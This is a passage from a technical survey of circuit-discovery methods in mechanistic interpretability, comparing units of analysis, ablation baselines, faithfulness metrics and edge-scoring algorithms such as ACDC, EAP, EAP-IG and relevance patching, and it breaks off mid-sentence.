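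When all four places hold the same prompt, this is the original model. To test whether $f_1$ uses $f_0$, one puts the contrast prompt into $x_3$ and leaves the other three unchanged.

Suppose that $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ multiplies its input by ten, the original input is 1 and the contrast input is 3. The intact model gives 33. Ablating the node $f_0$ by replacing its output with its value on the contrast input gives 77, a change of 44. Changing only $x_3$ gives 73 and changing only $x_1$ gives 37, so 40 of the change of 44 goes through $f_1$ and 4 goes straight to the output.

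This technique is called path patching. Wang and colleagues introduced it in a narrower form, to measure the effect of one head on another. They replace the sending head's output with its output on an altered prompt, hold all other heads at their original values, and record what the receiving head would compute. In a final run, they insert only that recorded value. They let the MLP blocks recompute, so the "direct" effect of one head on another includes any effect that passes through the MLP blocks between them.

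Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* copies nodes in the same way but also tests claims about what information each route carries. In its introductory example, the hypothesis is that a network takes several numbers as input, node A checks whether the first is greater than 3, node B checks whether the second is, and a later node computes whether either check succeeded. If so, A's output for (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its output for (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both, and B should not depend on the first number at all. The test therefore preserves whether the first number exceeds 3 in A's input and replaces that number at random in B's input, which is possible only if each route has its own copy of the input.

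Paths have two drawbacks as units. First, there are too many to test individually. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of twelve heads or none, and then through the MLP block or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over twelve layers, even without separating queries, keys, values or token positions. Researchers therefore test groups of paths chosen to fit a hypothesis. Second, every copy of a node still computes everything the node computes. If two tasks send different signals along the same path, copying cannot separate them, and the nodes themselves have to be divided into smaller units.

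### Token positions

A component runs at every token position and may serve a different function at each. In the docstring model, for example, one head acts as an induction head in one part of the prompt and attends to indentation in another. A circuit that ignores positions represents this head as a single node. Giving each position its own node separates the two functions without splitting the head into smaller parts.

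Ignoring positions can also distort the search for a circuit. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, its scores add up to zero and it is left out of the circuit, even though it matters strongly at both positions. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small. Letting scores cancel across positions changed about 17% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, compared with 4% between different samples of prompts. Letting small effects add up across positions changed about as many edges as cancellation did.

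The study's own method scores every edge separately at each position and adds edges that run between positions through attention. When GPT-2 small continued "from 1741 to the year 17", the method's circuits were about as faithful as position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Much smaller circuits also reached high faithfulness on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. However, the method has to search a much larger graph, with nearly 26 million edges for an average IOI prompt in Llama-3-8B.

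Prompts of different lengths are a further difficulty, since the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. The study handles this with schemas, which divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. A language model can write schemas that work about as well as human ones if it is also given information on which tokens influence the model under study. Without this information, the language model put all four digits of the starting year into one span. The human schema separates the first two digits from the last two, which the answer must exceed.

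Spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so the study treated IOI prompts that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary" as two datasets. Comparing circuits for different tasks is harder, because the second "John" in an IOI prompt has no counterpart in a sentence about a war. Positions separate functions well within one kind of prompt, but overlap between the circuits for two tasks is meaningful only where their spans can be matched.

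### Single neurons

If neurons are the nodes, GPT-2 small has 36,864 nodes in its MLP blocks, and the models in Li and Subramani's study have between 229,376 and 350,208. For some years the evidence seemed to be against using neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared them with learned features, which a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. The task was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m, for example choosing "like" over "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

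Marks and colleagues, however, used "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of the vectors inside the model, including the vectors that components write into the residual stream. An MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After that second multiplication, each coordinate is a mixture of all the hidden neurons, and nothing in the architecture makes it a natural unit.

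*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the numbers from before the second multiplication. The circuits were about a hundred times smaller than those made of output coordinates. A better method of scoring neurons closed the remaining gap to learned features. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

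These experiments treated only MLP neurons as nodes, so the attention heads kept running whether or not the task needed them. The small number of nodes therefore describes only part of the computation. The same is true of the IOI circuit, which leaves out the MLP blocks instead. There are also far more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned the edges among 1,000 leading neurons, they needed around 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

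The clearest example of what one can learn from neurons is Arora and colleagues' study of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Their search returned 257 neurons. By hand, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found the same six groups with learned features in Claude Haiku 3.5. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's answer as expected for all but one group. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

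The experiment shows that some neurons have an identifiable role in the answer, but not that the whole circuit is readable, since 234 of the 257 neurons are outside the six groups. Even the neurons in the groups are not specific to the concepts they stand for here. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words that end in "un". A neuron-level circuit can reveal sharing that is not visible in a block-level circuit, but a single neuron may still serve several purposes.

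### Learned features

Learned features are an attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder, the network that Marks and colleagues used, rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, or feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. Training pushes most of these strengths to zero on any given input. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the remaining part of $x$. Pythia-70m has only 54 heads and MLP blocks, but separate autoencoders for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream give it nearly 590,000 features.

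Human raters who saw samples of features and neurons found the features much easier to interpret. Features can also show when two circuits reuse the same components. Marks and colleagues found that the circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") overlaps considerably with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). In the first circuit, some features detect the number of the subject, others detect the start of the intervening phrase, and others promote the matching verb form. However, the version of this circuit that was small enough to annotate had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

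Features also made it possible to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender while keeping its reliance on profession. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender coincided perfectly. They then examined the 67 features in its circuit and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 88%, while agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. Ablating 55 neurons gave 76% for profession and 73% for gender, even though Marks and colleagues used balanced labels to help choose those neurons. Since "neuron" again included output coordinates, this comparison probably understates how well ablating neurons can work.

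A circuit made of features also needs error terms, which stand for the activity that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, these errors make up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and a circuit has to include them as nodes to match the model. Removing the residual-stream errors severely reduced the faithfulness that any circuit could reach. Each error node is an entire vector of unexplained activity, so counting it as one node greatly understates its size. For the same reason, we can tell little from a shared error node about what two tasks have in common.

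### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model, whereas a transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the outputs of the MLP blocks from that layer on. The approximate output of block $\ell$ is

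$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ determines what they write into block $\ell$. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

With these features in place of the MLP blocks, an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes that make up the difference and fix the attention patterns at their original values. These additions guarantee an exact match with the original model on that prompt, but the mechanisms can still differ, so they check the important steps by changing features in the original model.

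The resulting attribution graph has nodes for features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. Each edge is the strength of the source feature times a weight that is fixed for that prompt, and the edges into a feature add up to its input. An error node has no incoming edges, so influence cannot be traced back past it. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders, which imitate one layer at a time.

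Attribution graphs hide the sharing of heads, because the heads are not nodes. Their copying is included in the edges, and their attention patterns are fixed. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" seems to have hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects where heads attend, which the graph leaves out. Cross-layer features can also hide steps within the MLP blocks. For an analogy about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven similar features, while the cross-layer version had features only in the first layer.

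Researchers disagree about whether features are worth this effort. Ameisen and colleagues found features better than neurons on all their measures, but their neuron baseline set every activation below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that a fair test would run the same tracing method with ordinary neurons in place of the transcoder. Neurons need no extra training and leave no error terms. Given Arora and colleagues' results, neurons are the reasonable default for MLP blocks, at least until someone runs that test.

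### Matching the unit to the claim

Attention heads are the natural unit for a claim about how information moves between tokens, with separate nodes for each position and separate edges for queries, keys and values. Whole MLP blocks can support a claim that the model needs a certain layer for a task, but not one about what that layer computes. A claim about an intermediate step, such as inferring Texas from Dallas before answering Austin, needs a circuit of neurons or features. A report of a feature circuit should state how much of the result depends on error nodes.

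A claim that two circuits share a component needs to be checked with more than one kind of unit. The next step is to compare the edges and paths that leave a shared head, or the neurons in a shared MLP block. If the overlap persists, reuse becomes more plausible. If it disappears, the circuits may be using different parts of the same component, but some of the difference may also be noise, since Li and Subramani found that neuron-level circuits vary much more between prompts for the same task. None of these units, except perhaps features, will isolate a function that is spread over several heads, so some researchers divide the weight matrices themselves in such cases.

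## Choosing the task, the contrast prompts and the ablation

Besides choosing units, a researcher has to define the behaviour in measurable terms. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) treats a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that gives the correct answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. Isolating a circuit also requires an ablation and usually a set of contrast prompts. These choices determine whether components shared by several tasks appear in the circuit.

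### A toy example

In a toy example, a model's logit difference, here called the margin, is $s \times a$, where $s$ signals that a name should come next and $a$ signals which name. On every prompt $s = 1$, while $a$ is 2 on the clean prompt and −2 on the contrast prompt. The table gives the margin on the clean prompt after each ablation, with means taken over the two prompts.

| Part ablated | Interchange | Mean | Zero |
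|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $s$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $a$ | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Interchanging $s$ replaces a 1 with another 1, so the margin stays at 2. Zeroing $s$ reduces the margin to 0. The circuit is therefore {s, a} under zero ablation and {a} under interchange ablation.

We can add a second task with margin $s \times b$, where $b$ behaves like $a$. Zero ablation gives the circuits {s, a} and {s, b}, which share one of three components, an overlap of 1/3. Interchange ablation gives {a} and {b}, with an overlap of 0. The model is the same in both cases, so whether the tasks share a component depends on the baseline we measure against.

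Testing a circuit in isolation is ambiguous in the same way. If everything outside {a} takes its value from the contrast prompt, $s$ is still 1 and the circuit reproduces the full margin of 2, but if everything outside is set to zero, the margin is 0. Yu and colleagues object to the outside help that the circuit gets in the first case.

Mean ablation also depends on the reference prompts. $s$ might average 0.5 over ordinary text, where a name comes next only some of the time. Replacing $s$ with that mean would halve the margin, so $s$ would count as part of the circuit again.

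The nearly constant token states that Sun and colleagues linked to attention sinks are probably a real example of such a part. Swapping them between prompts should change little, but zeroing them would disturb many heads.

### What the contrast prompt holds constant

Interchange ablation can reveal a part only if its output differs between the two prompts. Each position in GPT-2 uses information only from itself and earlier positions, so everything computed at positions before the first changed token is identical in both prompts, and interchange ablation there has no effect.

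For IOI, Wang and colleagues' contrast prompts contain three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, keep the original first clause and replace only the second "John". The induction heads use the output of head 4.11 at "went" to detect the repeated name, but this output is the same in the original prompt and Rai and colleagues' contrast prompt, so interchanging it changes nothing. With three new names, the output carries information about a different person, so the ablation can reveal its effect. Head 4.11 is also part of the circuit for repeated sequences, so the choice of contrast prompt can determine whether the two circuits appear to share it.

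The same thing happens in entity binding, a task in which the model reads a list of objects in lettered boxes and then names the object in one of them. Rai and colleagues' contrast prompts change only the letter in the question. The model processes the whole list identically in both prompts before it reaches that letter, so the resulting circuit can show how the model looks up the object but not how it stored the object's location.

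Changing the contrast can affect the size of a circuit more than the mechanism it describes. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of constructing contrast sequences for repeat detection in ESM-3, a protein model. Circuits found with substitutions based on BLOSUM, a standard table of amino-acid similarity, were largely contained in the circuits found with the other three methods.

### How far the scores move

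Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a larger set of these choices than earlier work had. They identified six ways in which ablation experiments vary:

- the units of the graph
- whether researchers ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- whether the ablation covers all token positions or only specified ones
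- whether it damages a clean run or restores a run on the contrast prompt
- whether it applies to the circuit or to everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier works compared had made the same choices. Even tests that sound equivalent can differ. For example, restoring the circuit's nodes in a contrast run lets the clean signal travel along edges outside the circuit, while ablating all outside edges in a clean run confines the signal to the circuit.

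Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They mean-ablated the nodes outside the circuit, which left every edge between the remaining heads in place, including edges that are not in their description of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median recovery rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favored the right name by a larger margin than the whole model does. Scores were lower with interchange ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token position than at only the specified ones. Some combinations of settings gave scores below zero.

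The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives the IOI circuit a substantially higher score. On single prompts, some scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace such extremes mostly to prompts on which the full model's effect, the denominator of the score, is close to zero.

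Results for the docstring circuit were no more stable. The original paper reported that the circuit predicted the right argument name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. It described the circuit as edges at particular token positions but tested it by replacing whole heads at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, interchange ablation made the circuit look much less faithful than reported, while mean ablation made it look more faithful than reported. Accuracy fell sharply when they restricted the circuit to its stated positions, which suggests that it depends on computation elsewhere in the prompt.

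A third case shows that interchange ablation adds information as well as removing it. Researchers had located the part of Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model leaves about 33% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. Interchange-ablating it leaves 0%, because the contrast prompt always names an athlete from another sport and so inserts a specific wrong answer. The circuit alone also scored 0% when the rest of the model was interchange-ablated. This doesn't refute the original work, which aimed only to locate the recall, but a reader who saw only that score would think the circuit worthless.

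Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a task only together with a choice of ablation. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that were "x". One edge carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Like $s$ in the toy example, this edge is necessary under zero ablation but not under interchange ablation. Conmy and colleagues had included it in the correct circuit, and found that none of three search methods based on interchange ablation fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the ablation and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

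On this view, zero ablation suits the question of how GPT-2 completes an IOI prompt, including how it predicts that a name should follow. Mean ablation over similar prompts suits the narrower question of how it selects the name once a name is due. The weakness of zero ablation is that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output, as Li and Subramani point out. If a head's output always contains the same large vector, later components have adapted to it, and zeroing the head may do damage that has little to do with the task. A part that appears only under zero ablation may therefore be common support, or removing it may just disrupt the model.

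### Routes without contrast prompts

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use neither ablation nor contrast prompts. Their method starts from the model's final state and works backwards. Each state in the residual stream is a sum of vectors, and a vector $z$ counts for more the closer it is to the sum $y$:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z-y\rVert_1,\ 0\right).$$

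Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The importance of a contribution is its proximity divided by the total for all contributions. If two components write (3, 1) and (1, 1), their sum is (4, 2), the proximities are 4 and 2, and the importances are 2/3 and 1/3. The method keeps contributions whose importance is above a threshold, then repeats the step for the states they came from. It needs one run of the model and took 5 seconds on IOI, while ACDC takes 8 minutes for a batch of 50 prompts.

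The routes for IOI consisted largely of heads from the published circuit, but they also included several heads outside it that were active on nearly every prompt. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head was active on the contrast prompts, these extra heads disappeared, just as $s$ does in the toy example. The previous token heads were important on both kinds of prompt.

On 1,000 sentences of web text, almost all the previous token heads in Llama 2 7B were by far the most important heads in their layers. Heads that join the pieces of a word also ranked high, but only at the later pieces. Other heads were specialised. Those that mattered most for addition were among the least important on general text, and different heads stood out for computer code and for languages other than English. So a few heads are candidates for common support, and a circuit search with closely matched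 contrast prompts can easily miss them.

Importance in this sense differs from necessity. A component that writes a large vector in a direction no later component reads would count as important, while one that writes a small vector that determines the answer might not. The method also takes each head's attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

The difference shows in the task of continuing "from 1517 to 15" with a larger number. The original study of this task used contrast prompts whose first year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found the same heads important on those prompts as on the real ones, since the model must still find a number above 01. The heads associated with the comparison became less important when the year ended in "00" instead. They take this as a sign that circuits found by ablation are fragile. However, a head can be equally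 active on two prompts and write something different on each, and interchange ablation detects that difference. Their result shows that contrast prompts ending in "01" still require the comparison, but not that the original study's ablations missed it.

### What counts as one task

A circuit search usually averages the importance of each edge over all prompts, which assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested a case where this is clearly false. They ran the search on an even mix of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, and kept the top 5% of edges in Llama 3.1 8B. In the scores below, 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every edge ablated.

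| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. Of its edges, 55% appear only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore can't show that a set of prompts relies on one mechanism. The effect is common, but it was absent in two of nine task pairs when edges were scored with a cruder method.

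Next, Rai and colleagues varied the prompts within four tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI or replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They made 32 variants and found a separate circuit for each on up to three models, which gave 136 pairs. For each pair, they tested whether the circuit from one variant also worked on the other. They counted a transfer as failed when the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than the score varies when the test prompts are resampled.

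| Transfer between variants | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Works in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| Works in one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Works in neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

For comparison, two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant have an overlap of 0.58, and two random sets of the same size have an overlap of 0.026. Overlap is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a circuit will transfer in one direction or both.

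Circuits can transfer much better in one direction than in the other. In Qwen2.5 7B, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight scored only 0.27 on questions about the last item, compared with 0.93 for the last-item circuit. The last-item circuit scored 1.22 on first-item questions, higher than the first-item circuit's 0.80. The last-item circuit may contain a more general mechanism, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

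Some of these failures are weak evidence of separate mechanisms. In one of the seven pairs that fail both ways, one circuit scored 0.92 but counts as failing because the dedicated circuit scored 0.98. The threshold also accounts for random variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit search. In GPT-2, the circuit from IOI prompts that begin with the repeated name scored 0.85 on a mixture of both name orders, while the mixture's own circuit scored 0.73. If a search can miss the better circuit for its own prompts, transfer can also fail without any difference in the model's mechanisms. The strongest evidence of separate mechanisms comes from changing names to "Person X", where transfer failed in both directions in all three models.

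To find such divisions without knowing the variants in advance, Rai and colleagues group prompts by the edges that matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2, each of the seven groups contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that fail both ways. For the other pairs, its circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

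Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would tie tasks to the model's computation, but it would make "this task has one circuit" true by definition. The boundaries of the task would also depend on the ablation, because the circuit does.

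*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a reason to be cautious about differences between the circuits found for variants of a task. The study varied only how common the tokens were in a copying task and found different circuits for rare and common tokens. But edges selected for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own. The small advantage on their own range was statistically significant under interchange ablation, but it vanished under zero ablation and was not significant in any of the five models under mean ablation.

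### Choosing and reporting a baseline

1. Write down which parts of the behaviour the circuit should explain and which it may take for granted. For IOI, decide whether the circuit should include the model's recognition that a name comes next.
2. Construct contrast prompts that change only what the circuit should explain. Note the first token at which each pair differs, because interchange ablation cannot reveal anything that happens earlier.
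3. Use interchange or mean ablation for a choice made in a given context, and zero ablation for a claim that the circuit produces the behaviour unaided. Ablate edges if the circuit consists of edges, and respect token positions if it specifies them.
4. Repeat the search with a second ablation and list the parts that appear under only one. Li and Subramani, for instance, reran their main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.
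5. Find circuits for a few variants of the prompts separately, and test each on the others, before pooling them as one task.
6. When comparing two tasks, use the same ablation for both and contrast prompts that hold the same things constant. Report the overlap next to that of two circuits for the same task and that of random sets of the same size.
7. Publish the prompts, the rule for correct answers and the measure of success, along with all six of Miller and colleagues' choices. For mean ablation, add the reference prompts and their number, and for any percentage, state whether it is a ratio of averages or an average of ratios.

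## Finding the subgraph

After choosing the units, the prompts and the ablation, a researcher still has to find the edges that belong to the circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore $2^{32491}$ possible subgraphs, so every search method relies on shortcuts. Most methods need a computational graph, prompts paired with contrast prompts, and a number that measures the behaviour.

### Removing edges one at a time

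ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph $G$ and whittles it down to a subgraph $H$. It visits the nodes from the output back to the input and, at each node, tries the incoming edges one by one, usually those from the latest layers first. To try an edge $e$, it interchange-ablates $e$ together with everything it has already removed. The edge goes for good if

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{e\}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

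$D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the subgraph's predicted probabilities are from the full model's and is zero when they agree. The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher one gives a smaller circuit. The search ends when it has tried every edge.

Each trial requires running the model, so the compute needed grows with the number of edges. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, which is too many for ACDC to handle.

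Because ACDC compares each removal with the current subgraph, its result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges carry the same signal, ACDC can remove the first without harm but must then keep the second. Many small contributions cause a similar problem. Suppose twenty edges each add 0.1 to the logit difference, and the divergence equals the square of the total reduction in that difference. The first removal raises the divergence by 0.01, the second by 0.03 and the sixth by 0.11. With $\tau = 0.1$, ACDC removes five of these edges and keeps fifteen, although all twenty contribute equally. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results on one task, the continuation of repeated text.

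ACDC also tends to miss heads that work against the right answer. It found the negative name movers of the IOI circuit only at very small thresholds, and not at all when it used the logit difference instead of the divergence.

ACDC tests a shared head's edges one by one, so it can keep the head in the circuit with only the connections the task uses. But it runs these tests only on the task's own prompts, so it can't distinguish edges that only this task needs from edges that every other task also needs.

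### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the prompt and once on the contrast prompt, then make one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient of the measure $M$ at the input of every component, which is the rate at which $M$ changes as that input changes. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

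$$(z'_u - z_u)^T\, \nabla_v M(x),$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the prompt $x$ and $z'_u$ its output on the contrast prompt. This would be the exact effect of ablating the edge if $M$ changed at a constant rate all the way from one value to the other. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. Choosing $k$ takes the place of a stopping rule, and the cost per prompt pair is two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

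An example shows where the estimate fails. Suppose an edge delivers a number $z$ to a neuron, and the neuron adds $\max(0, z)$ to the logit difference. On the prompt $z$ is 1, and on the contrast prompt it is −3. Ablating the edge changes $z$ from 1 to −3, which switches the neuron off and lowers the logit difference by 1. EAP multiplies the slope at $z=1$, which is 1, by the change in $z$, which is −4, so it estimates a fall of 4. If we swap the prompts, ablation raises the logit difference by 1, but EAP estimates no change because the slope at −3 is zero. The last column of the table is for a refinement that averages the slope over five points.

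| Prompt | Contrast prompt | True effect | EAP | Five-point average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 1$ | $z = -3$ | −1 | −4 | −1.6 |
| $z = -3$ | $z = 1$ | +1 | 0 | +0.8 |

Errors of this kind are common in real models. In the small docstring model, EAP scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. For the edges with the largest errors, Syed and colleagues found the pattern in the first row, where the effect levelled off on the way to the contrast value, so the linear estimate overshot. Even so, EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

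EAP can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence between the intact model and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. *AtP* (2024) describes two other ways an important part can score near zero. The first is saturated attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in its query has little effect, though a large change might matter. The second is that positive and negative effects can cancel out.

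A shared component's effects can cancel when it is scored as a whole. In the linear estimate, a component's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. A head that raises the logit difference by 2 through one reader and lowers it by 1.9 through another scores 0.1 as a node. A node-level search would probably drop this head, whereas an edge-level search keeps both connections.

Repairing the errors may take little compute, since a few components seem to cause most of them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the total error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring all heads in the usual way, flagging the unreliable scores, and then using a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes, to correct only those.

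### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the flat slopes with a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings $e'$ of the contrast prompt into the embeddings $e$ of the original in $n$ steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^T\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{n}(e-e')\right).$$

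The paper uses five steps. In the first row of the table, the five values of $z$ are −2.2, −1.4, −0.6, 0.2 and 1. The slope is 0 at the first three and 1 at the last two, so the average slope is 0.4 and the score is −1.6. With more steps, the score approaches the true value of −1.

In a real model, blending the prompts changes every edge at once, so EAP-IG does not simply approximate the ablation of one edge. Suppose two edges carry the values $a$ and $b$, and the logit difference is $a + b$, capped at 1. Both values are 1 on the prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Ablating either edge alone changes nothing, so its exact effect is zero, and EAP also gives zero. On the blended prompts, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1, and the slope with respect to each is 1 for the first half of the range and 0 for the second. With many steps, EAP-IG therefore scores each edge at about −0.5, and the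 two scores add up to about −1, which is the change in logit difference from ablating both edges.

This may help explain why EAP-IG gave more faithful circuits than EAP on four of six tasks in GPT-2 small, even though its scores were not consistently closer to the exact effects. On IOI, though, exact patching was clearly better than both. Its circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those of EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6.

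Hanna and colleagues build each circuit with a greedy search over the scored edges, then delete any node left without an input or without an output. They look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. On subject-verb agreement, the deletion step left nothing of EAP's circuits with 100 or 200 edges, and EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this because they gave a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which supplies the identity of each token. A circuit without this shared edge fails the faithfulness test, so a good search has to include it, even though it reveals little about agreement.

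EAP-IG is now the usual choice. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends it as the default. Li and Subramani also used it to find their Gemma 2 circuits, which consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the difference in activations but multiplies it by something other than the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the parts that contributed. The score of a component $u$ is

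$$(z'_u - z_u)^T \rho_u,$$

where $\rho_u$ is its propagation coefficient. In practice, one computes the coefficients with an ordinary backward pass in which some quantities count as constants:

- In layer normalisation, the number that the layer divides by is constant.
- A GPT-2 neuron multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and this factor is constant.
- In an attention head, the attention weights can be constant too.
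- Where a layer multiplies two signals together, each gets half the credit.

Relevance patching takes the same amount of compute as EAP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for the gradient-based method and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

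Relevance patching doesn't remove every error of the linear estimate. For the neuron in the table, the constant factor is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the same as the slope, so both mistakes remain. If the rule for attention holds the attention weights constant, a component's score also omits its effect on where a later head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers. Differences like these can change the circuit, and Li and Subramani found only a weak correlation between the scores of EAP-IG and RelP.

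When relevance patching scores whole components, it gives a shared head a single score for everything the head does on the task's prompts. Like EAP, it doesn't use other tasks in the calculation.

### Learning a mask

The methods so far score edges separately or remove them in sequence. Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, chooses all edges together by training a mask over them while the model's weights stay frozen. Each edge from $u$ to $v$ has a mask value $m_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, and component $v$ reads

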